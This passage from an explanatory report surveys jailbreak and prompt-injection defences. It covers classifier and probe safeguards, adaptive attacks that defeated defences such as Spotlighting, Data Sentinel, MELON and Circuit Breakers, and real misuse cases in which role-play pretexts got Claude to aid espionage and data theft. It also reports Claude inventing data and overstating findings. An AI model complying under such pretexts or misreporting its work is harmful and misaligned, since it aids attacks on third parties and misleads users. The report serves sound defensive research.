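Two stages also help with the base-rate problem. In the final system, the first check sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second, which would be 55,000 of the million requests in the example above. If these include 99 of the 100 harmful ones, 0.18% of the requests the second check receives are harmful, 18 times the share in all traffic.

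The final system replaces the lightweight first classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the main model's internal activity. The model already produces thousands of numbers as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for one publicly available model, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

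Training the probe was harder than using it. Each training conversation has a single label, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each token a weight that depends on its score z:

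wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zᵢ)

Two tokens with scores of −3 and +3 would get 0.2% and 99.8% of the weight. A harmless opening therefore has almost no influence on training, while a confident false alarm gets a heavy penalty. The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not get a whole conversation flagged.

On about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe did almost as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tended to miss different attacks. The final system therefore uses a roughly equal mix of both scores.

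Since the probe uses the main model's internal activity, it may also be harder to deceive with a code that the model understands but a smaller classifier does not. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that internal activity is much harder for attackers to manipulate than the final answer.

The next table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak here is one that drew answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions.

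| Design | Computing cost of the checks (older pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

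The final system saves a large amount of compute. According to Anthropic, it adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in robustness is less certain because the testers found so few serious jailbreaks. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 of them on average, and if each was found independently, there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and prizes between some rounds, and the designs protected different models.

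Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the older pair worked on all eight questions, and participants took 27 hours on average to find them. One jailbreak worked on all eight questions against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours of work. Nobody found such a jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours.

That result partly depends on who did the testing. The paid participants had not found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence either, but according to a footnote in the paper, outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

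Anthropic also says that the final system refuses 87% fewer harmless requests than the original. The 87% figure compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. That earlier rate came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The reduction is only about a third if the comparison uses the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older pair. The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which the system recorded what it would have blocked but let it through.

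### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, works with companies to attack their systems and reports the weaknesses it finds to them. By December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information that was almost as accurate as what an unprotected model of similar ability would give.

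The effort needed to jailbreak a model has risen sharply in some cases. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. On the earlier model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. On the later one, experts needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to invent a new technique.

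The comparison covers two selected models, so it does not show that all models improved at the same rate. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given the same month, Davies (2025) described working time as a rough measure that his team at the institute was trying to improve on. Time also depends on the testers' skill, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

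Protection varied widely by subject. Davies described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. This fits with companies adding dedicated classifiers for biology and few other subjects. It also explains why a company can report strong test results for a new model while users post successful jailbreaks within hours of its release, since the company and the users may be testing different subjects.

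Times also differed between providers, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. In data from the 2025 red-teaming competition, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness.

The UK AI Security Institute's later biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of further vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

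### Whether a higher cost is enough

These results could mean that classifiers always fail in the end. By the end of 2025, the institute had broken every system it had tested, and Davies expected attacks to become more sophisticated along with the defences. He told his audience that the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated opponents. The hours of expert work needed to break a model now help protect it, but automated search could greatly reduce them.

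The other view is that a breakable defence can still be useful if it makes attacks expensive enough. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for two of the four models it tested. Many people who might misuse a model have neither the skill nor the patience of a professional tester.

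Attackers who get past the classifiers may get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. With two jailbreaks that split up the request and disguised the answer, its score fell to 32.3% for one and 49% for the other. A novice following such answers could not easily tell which parts were wrong. But the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

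The protection classifiers provide depends heavily on whether each attacker has to repeat the work of finding a jailbreak. If an expert spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and posts it online, others can use it in minutes, as people did with DAN. The protection then lasts only if the provider quickly finds the jailbreak and fixes the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one.

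For biological weapons, the evidence suggests that classifiers hinder jailbreaks enough to matter. The time needed for a jailbreak increased from minutes to hours, a weapons project requires many correct answers, and the provider has a chance to notice the attempts. The case is much weaker for harms that need only one answer, and for subjects without a dedicated classifier, where a jailbreak may still take only ten minutes.

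Strong protection on one model does not remove the danger if other models with the same abilities are poorly protected. Developing a model with a given ability gets cheaper over time, and anyone who can download a model's files can remove its refusals and switch off the classifiers around it. The institute therefore describes the benefit of protection as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and others can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. In December 2025, it estimated that downloadable models were four to eight months behind closed ones.

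## Twelve published defences tested again

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its classifiers and let them change their methods whenever an attack was blocked. Most researchers who publish a defence test it far less severely, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). They run a fixed list of old attacks, or a standard attack program with little computing power and no adjustment to the defence. The 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences with attacks designed to beat each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but in the new tests the rates were above 90% for most of them.

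These tests used jailbreaks against only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, and prompt injection against the other ten. The prompt injection results still matter for jailbreaks because developers defend against both with extra instructions, training on examples of attacks, and classifiers.

### What a static test leaves out

The paper's title refers to the order of events. A defender has to commit to a defence, and the attacker can then study it and respond. If S(a, d) is the success rate of attack a against defence d, a static test measures S for a few attacks that someone chose before d existed. What the defender needs to know is the success rate of the best attack available:

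max over a of S(a, d)

Every test gives only a lower limit for the highest success rate an attack can reach. If an old attack succeeds 2% of the time and a new one 96%, the maximum is at least 96%. If every attack a tester tries fails, the maximum may still be high because of an attack the tester did not think of. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no experiment can prove a defence robust. An experiment is convincing when the testers try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail.

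Even a defence that does nothing can score close to perfect on a static test if the model itself resists the attack. The standard attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions, never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, whether or not the team had added a defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same result for Claude Haiku 4.5, where the attack worked 0.3% of the time with no defence.

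Developers have begun to acknowledge the problem. *AutoPI* (2026) quotes a recent system card, which warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". The paper also cites an earlier study in which adaptive attackers with access to the models' internals achieved attack success rates above 50% against all eight agent defences.

### How the team attacked

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's files and can calculate how each change to the input would affect the output. At the next level, the attacker sees only the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the finished text, as users of commercial chatbots usually do.

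The attacks used gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, search, and human red-teaming, in which people try to break the system by hand. Like AutoDAN, all four repeatedly propose texts, score them, and keep and revise the better ones.

For each defence, the team chose the attacks it thought most likely to work and mostly used the test from the original paper. It used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, for the two jailbreak defences, and 80 scenarios from AgentDojo for most of the others. Because the attacks and tests varied, the results do not rank the defences.

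The search had up to 800 tries in each AgentDojo scenario and needed only one to succeed, so its success rates don't measure the chance that a single planted email would work.

### How the defences did

Three of the defences, including Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. AgentDojo's static attack had success rates as low as 1% against these two defences, but the adaptive search raised them above 95% for both.

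RPO is the prompt-based defence against jailbreaks. Its developers used a program to find wording that makes a model refuse known attacks, much as attackers do to find wording that makes it comply. An attack using reinforcement learning got past RPO on 98% of requests, and a gradient-based attack did so on 96%. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked against these three defences and the kinds that worked without them.

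Three more defences train the model on examples of attacks. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes one such method. The developers insert an instruction from a different task at a random place in the data for an ordinary task. The original model answers both tasks, and training then teaches it to prefer the answer to the user's task. The defence needs no extra computation once training is over.

AgentDojo's static attack had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta-SecAlign, but the search reached 96%. It reached 100% against Llama 3.3 70B, the model Meta-SecAlign was made from. Meta-SecAlign's training raised the median number of tries before the first success from 14 to 37, so it slowed the attacker but rarely stopped him.

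StruQ trains a model to take instructions only from a reserved part of its input and to treat the rest as data. The new attack succeeded in every case the team tried, usually by imitating the operator's instructions.

The Circuit Breakers defence trains a model so that the internal activity behind a harmful answer breaks down before the answer is complete. Nasr and colleagues' attack reached a 100% success rate against it on HarmBench. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a separate test by Schwinn and Geisler, who also reached 100% on both published models by making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. Their attack altered the numbers into which a model converts its input, which a user of a hosted chatbot cannot do. Nasr and colleagues used text that a person could type, although their program also relied on the model's output probabilities to find it.

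Four of the defences are detectors, separate models that look for attacks in what the agent reads. Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google has not published the design of the fourth, Model Armor. When the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search beat PIGuard in 71% of scenarios and each of the other three in at least 90%. PromptGuard belongs to the same family as the classifier that stopped every AutoDAN prompt in Chu and colleagues' static test.

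Many of the texts that got through looked like routine office notes, so a stricter detector would also have blocked real mail.

The last two defences depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel instructs a detector model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text it is checking. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it. The original paper reported that Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks. The new attack got past it every time and made the target model do a task other than the user's with more than 80% accuracy.

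MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the text the agent was reading, and MELON raises an alarm. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about MELON, because some texts happened to trigger the forbidden call only in the first run. When the attacker knew the published design and could aim for texts with this effect, the rate rose to 95%.

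The table shows the AgentDojo results for two models. "Tasks completed" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished when nobody was attacking it.

| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
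| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

Several defences barely reduced the success of even the static attack on Gemini. The 1% for Spotlighting came from a test on Meta-SecAlign, a model that already resisted that attack. On Gemini, only MELON and PIGuard blocked the static attack every time but often failed against adaptive attacks, and both made the agent much less useful. PIGuard, the most resistant defence, cut the share of completed tasks by almost half.

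GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks better than Gemini, both with every defence and without any. The team believes that a larger budget would break it too, but did not test this.

### The human competition

More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges combined an office task from AgentDojo with an action the agent was not supposed to take. Participants wrote text for the agent to read and could watch its reasoning and tool calls. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell participants that a defence might be in place.

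The search attack had also tried 29 of these scenarios. It succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in each. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try the same scenario and the search had one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

Success rates per submission are a weaker measure of the defences. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 43.7% with Spotlighting. The rate was also higher with PromptGuard, at 23.8% compared with 9.3% without it. The defences probably did not cause these increases. Different people may have attempted the defended and undefended versions, or participants may have reused texts that had already worked. MELON seemed to cut the rate from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, but participants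 still produced 69 successful attacks against it.

The paper states that participants beat every challenge, but its tables show a success rate of 0.0% for three combinations of model and defence. Rounding may explain this. The competition also used stricter scoring than the main text, counting a submission only if the agent finished the user's own task as well.

Competitions of this kind are expensive, but NIST, the US standards agency, argues that they give a better idea of how defences will hold up against real adversaries. Automated attacks are cheaper to repeat, but in these tests they missed weaknesses that people found.

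### When the automated judge is wrong

An attack program optimises for its judge's score, but a high score may not mean that the attack succeeded. In the test of StruQ, the program raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, although this revealed nothing about the defence. The attack on RPO and Circuit Breakers included the verdict of HarmBench's classifier in its score, so it could have learned to fool the classifier instead of the model. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all successful attacks by hand.

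*JailMeter* (2026) compared eight ways of judging jailbreaks on one set of answers. HarmBench's method agreed with the correct labels 79.7% of the time. It caught 80.8% of the successful jailbreaks, but only 52.7% of the answers it counted as successful actually were. These figures imply that about 22% of the answers were successful jailbreaks and that HarmBench's method would have reported about 34%.

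An attack can fool a safeguard classifier in the same way it can fool a judge. If developers use similar models for both, an attack that fools the safeguard may also fool the judge, and the developers would then record a harmful answer as safe.

AgentDojo's results depend less on such judgements, because a program checks whether the agent took the forbidden action. The competition's organisers still found cases where the check was wrong, and had people decide appeals.

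### Why training on known attacks does not generalise

Researchers had met the same problem with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can make a classifier mistake a dog for a car by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. One remedy is to add altered pictures with the correct labels to the training data. Some developers computed the alterations only once, before training. The classifier learned to handle those, but attackers then computed new ones against the retrained classifier.

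A better method computes the attack again at every step of training:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ) ]

Here θ is the model's adjustable numbers, x is a picture, δ is a permitted alteration, and the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner part finds the alteration that most damages the current model, and the outer part then adjusts the model to resist it. A fixed set of attacks contains alterations chosen to damage an earlier version of the model, which may not be the most damaging ones for the new version.

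Even the better method protects only against the alterations it searches through. Researchers can define these exactly for pictures, for instance as a small maximum change to each pixel, but not for text, because two requests with hardly a word in common can have the same meaning.

Adaptive tests can also be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published image defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. In *yet another broken defense* (2024), Carlini described a defence, accepted by a leading conference, that he could break by changing one line of code. When its developers sent a repair, another one-line change broke that too. Tramèr and Carlini also co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, which argues that language-model research is repeating these mistakes.

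Training a language model on more attacks does not necessarily protect it better. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran two automated attackers against a small model, Qwen3-4B. One succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. The other succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. After retraining on the larger collection, the model still failed in up to 47.5% of new test cases, compared with 27.5% after retraining on the smaller one.

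The larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of four such comparisons. But the test had only 40 cases, and Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already worked on them. The result above is 19 failures against 11, and the other three comparisons differ by only one or two cases. The experiment is good evidence that the extra attacks did not help, but only weak evidence that they made the defence worse.

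He et al. suspect that the attackers kept rewording a few successful tricks. To test this, they sorted each collection of attacks by technique and scored, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques explained a set of unseen attacks. The score stopped improving early in the collection process. When they rewarded an attacker for finding new techniques, the score rose to about 0.60, compared with about 0.20 for one of the original attackers on the same model.

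OpenAI has tried a method closer to the one that worked for images. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and several defending models together. The attacker earned a reward for each valid success, and the defenders earned one for resisting attacks while still completing their tasks. Whenever the defenders closed one weakness, the attacker had to look for another. The team used defenders with different weaknesses because an attacker trained against a single defender tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks.

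OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red succeeded against that model less than 4% of the time. On types of attack and task that the team had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted attacks between just over 50% and 89% of the time. These tests did not include OpenAI's other safeguards.

The 4% comes from the same attacker that supplied the training examples, so an attacker with different methods might do better. Wallace and colleagues, who include Nasr, write that robustness "remains far from solved". Training GPT-Red also took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, and few developers of defences have access to that much.

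### Objections to the study

Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no limit on the attacker's computing effort. They argue that this is normal in security research, where the aim is to find out whether a defence works, not how long a particular attacker needs. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors does not provide the kind of security that encryption does. A company may still care how much effort an attack takes, and Anthropic's production classifiers are useful partly because they make jailbreaking take a lot of effort. But the searches on AgentDojo did not take very much. Against PIGuard on Gemini, half of the successful searches needed no more than 46 tries, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200.

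The detector results are easier to question because the search received the detector's confidence score after each try, and real users never see that score. Ma and colleagues tested detectors with a weaker attacker, who learned only whether each attack had succeeded and could revise it over six rounds. On GPT-4o mini, PIGuard's failure rate rose from 0% under the static attack to 28.0%, and Protect AI's from 7.2% to 15.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard failed only 4.6% of the time.

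The static test was therefore misleading even with a modest attacker, but the adaptive rates were far below the earlier study's 71% and 90%. The two studies used different models and budgets, so the hidden scores may explain only part of the difference. Ma and colleagues also object that the earlier study is hard to repeat because people often helped produce its attacks.

How users phrase their requests also matters. In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o mini, PIGuard failed in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the whole task, and in 54.2% when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained. In the second case, a planted instruction can look like an ordinary item on a to-do list.

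*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested seven of the 12 defences on Qwen3-4B. Averaged across these defences, the most successful static attack on each had a success rate of 21.7%, and the most successful adaptive attack had a success rate of 41.8%. The static figure covers 420 cases, but the adaptive figure covers only 40, which the team had selected as vulnerable, so the selection may explain some of the gap.

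They say the defences fail because all seven judge whether a text looks or behaves like a known attack, and an attacker can change the wording while keeping the goal. They propose that the agent instead check whether its next action serves the user's request. Like CaMeL, this check could help against prompt injection but not against a jailbreak.

Another objection is that the study tested most defences alone, whereas companies combine them. It did include some pairs. The search succeeded in 61% of scenarios with PIGuard in front of plain Llama 3.3 70B, and in 64% with PIGuard in front of Meta-SecAlign. Adding Meta-SecAlign as a second defence raised the median number of tries from 45 to 93 but did not reduce the attacker's success rate.

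The study did not include attacks on a provider's complete set of safeguards, where monitoring or a ban might have stopped a search that needed dozens of tries.

The study also left out CaMeL and similar defences. Nasr and colleagues explain that these defences fix the agent's plan in advance, so the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. In Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

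Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as one part of a larger defence, because detectors are easy to install and stop unskilled or opportunistic attackers. They advise anyone who designs a new defence to spend some time trying to break it by hand, then publish it in a form that others can easily attack.

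## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code in 2025

Nasr and colleagues tested defences without the monitoring and account bans that a provider can add. Anthropic relied on both during a real attack in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, describes how a hacking group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude Code is an agent for programmers that can run commands and change files on a computer.

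Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Its investigators confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. They estimate that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions, perhaps four to six per campaign. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At its busiest, the agent often made several requests per second. Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected the figure a day later.

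### A believable role

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the attackers posed as employees of legitimate security companies and told the model that it was helping with defensive testing. The story was plausible because companies do hire outside penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The attackers also divided the operation into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually. Logan Graham of Anthropic told a US House hearing that the attackers had hacked neither the company nor the model's internal code, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

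Anthropic calls the deception role-play, and it resembles DAN in that both give the model a different role. But a DAN prompt openly asks for a character with no rules, and its many copies share wording that a classifier can learn to recognise. A security tester works within rules, so helping one can seem consistent with what the model's developer wants, and the request reads like an honest tester's. Wei and colleagues explained DAN by a conflict between following instructions and refusing harmful requests. A good pretext may leave the model with little conflict to detect. The pretexts that novices invented in Yu and colleagues' study may have worked for the same reason.

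The ordinary appearance of each task does not fully explain why Claude carried it out. The agent also took private data from victims and sorted it by intelligence value, which a real security tester would have little reason to do. Anthropic did not publish the conversations, so it is unclear whether Claude missed the harm or recognised it and continued, as some agents did in later tests.

### Which defences failed and which worked

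Refusal training failed once the attackers gave Claude a cover story. Limits on tools offered no protection either, because the attackers ran the agent themselves and chose its tools.

Anthropic's classifiers did not prevent the successful intrusions. The company later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks but does not say whether the earlier ones had flagged any of the requests. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time would have had difficulty detecting the attacks, since most exchanges would have looked like routine technical work.

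Anthropic says its monitoring eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. A single scan of a company's systems is routine, but rapid, continuous work against many unrelated organisations is harder to explain as a tester's job. Anthropic did not publish a start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the attackers went unnoticed.

A monitoring system that only counted attack techniques would not have singled out GTG-1002. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, about 80% of which had misused Claude Code. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk attackers used more than 30. The group received the highest possible risk score, 100, which Guru and colleagues attribute to the way it linked the steps together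 and let the agent carry them out. Anthropic is developing detection signals for this kind of use. However, the score is Anthropic's own, and its formula gives more points for using agentic tools, so it is not independent evidence of how dangerous the group was.

Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them during a ten-day investigation, but the bans could not recover stolen data or remove intruders from networks they had already entered. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to those networks on to other teams. Notifying the victims was therefore at least as important as the bans, because the victims could look for the intruders and shut them out.

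The agent's errors also slowed the attackers. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have login details that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Defenders can't count on this obstacle lasting, since more reliable models would make fewer errors.

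### Doubts about the evidence

Murray (2025) writes in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that some respected experts saw the report as a warning of what was coming, while many others were underwhelmed and thought the AI's role was unclear.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that outsiders had little to check because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other organisations find the same attackers in their own systems. He also said the attackers used standard techniques that existing tools already detect. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* includes his criticism and a reply from Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team. Klein said the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research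 labs and others. This may help those organisations, but it does not let the public verify the account. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, now lists the campaign and describes the group as having a "likely China nexus", but its entry closely follows Anthropic's account.

Another dispute concerned how autonomous the agent was. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really sped up or how often people had stepped in. According to VentureBeat, Klein told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers worked "literally with the click of a button". He told CyberScoop that people had first had to build the software behind that button, that this was the hardest part, and that the operation was "not fully automatic". He estimated that the same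 work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

These statements are compatible if the 80% to 90% covers running the attacks but not preparing them. Anthropic also treats the pace of the requests as proof of autonomy. The pace shows that nobody typed each request, but an ordinary script is fast too, and speed is weak evidence of how good the agent's decisions were. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls the operation "partially autonomous", which fits the evidence better than Anthropic's claim that the attack ran largely without human intervention.

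Klein linked the group to China because its infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security, and it mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. He said there was other evidence that he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would use a closely watched American model when it had access to private ones, and suggested that it wanted to be seen. Her theory is hard to test, but if she is right that a careful group would avoid Claude, Anthropic's monitoring will mostly catch the less careful ones.

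Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the security specialist Daniel Card called Anthropic's report a "marketing stunt". According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the case that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, doubted that attackers could get models to do things the models refuse to do for everyone else.

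Tentler's doubt is the easiest to answer. Attackers do not need special power over the models, since rewording by hand was enough to get most of the BrowserART agents to comply. Anthropic also had little reason to invent a failure of its own safeguards. The misuse and the pretext are therefore credible, but the degree of autonomy and the link to China rest largely on evidence that only Anthropic and its partners have seen.

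### The theft of Mexican government data

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the 2025 group's method had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. Anthropic detected no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards, although its investigators could have missed some.

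Two AI companies have confirmed one case from this period. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes research on it by Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up. An unknown hacker used Claude against Mexican government bodies for about a month, starting in December 2025. Gambit says the hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and voter records.

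The hacker's prompts, written in Spanish, asked Claude to act as an elite hacker, much as DAN prompts ask a model to play a character. The hacker also claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty, a reward that organisations offer for finding flaws in their systems. When the instructions included deleting logs, Claude objected, "In legitimate bug bounty, you don’t need to hide your actions". The hacker then stopped discussing the matter and gave Claude a detailed plan to follow. Claude complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks, though Anthropic says Claude still refused occasionally.

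Refusal training therefore helped the model detect the lie, but this only delayed the attack because the hacker could keep trying. The model's objection was evidence of misuse, and a provider could use such objections to decide which accounts to review.

Monitoring seems to have worked less well here than in the espionage campaign. Gambit found the hacker's conversations with Claude in publicly available material, and Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. By then the activity had lasted about a month, even though it began after Anthropic had announced better detection. Anthropic said its newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, includes probes that can disrupt misuse.

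Anthropic confirmed that the hacker had jailbroken Claude, and OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the same hacker's accounts. Gambit says ChatGPT gave the hacker useful advice, but OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help. The scale of the theft is less certain than the misuse. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that hackers had entered its systems. Gambit had a commercial interest in publicity, since it announced $61 million in funding on the day it published the research.

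### Why text cannot prove authorisation

In a 2026 post about its safeguards, Anthropic wrote that legitimate and harmful security work can differ only in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A penetration tester and an intruder may type the same request about the same system. The tester's work is legitimate because the system's owner has agreed to it, and that agreement exists outside the conversation. A user can paste in a contract, but it could be forged.

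Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a text can reveal:

odds of an attacker after reading = odds before × (share of attackers who write this ÷ share of honest testers who write this)

Suppose that 1% of the people who ask for help with a break-in test are attackers. If both groups claim authorisation equally often, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the probability that someone making the claim is an attacker stays at 1%. An instruction to delete logs is more informative. If 20% of attackers include one and only 0.1% of testers do, the fraction is 200 and the probability rises to about 67%.

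A model can therefore catch a careless liar, as Claude did in the Mexican case, but it can't confirm that someone is honest, because attackers can copy honest testers' wording. Refusing everyone who claims authorisation would stop the attackers, but in this example it would also turn away 99 testers for every attacker.

### Identity checks and vetted access

A provider can instead check the claim outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the safeguards on certain models for approved security professionals. In October 2026, Anthropic divided it into three tiers:

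| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, analysis of malicious software |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only, reviewed with the US government | Authorised testing of power grids and other critical systems |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details, and those that apply for the higher tiers must meet stricter security requirements. In-house red teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data so it can monitor for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time. Some activities, such as extortion, remain forbidden in every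 tier. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak Access.

Identity checks make bans more effective, because a provider that knows who an attacker is can reject him when he tries to open a new account. A verified user also risks more by lying, since the provider can give his name to the police.

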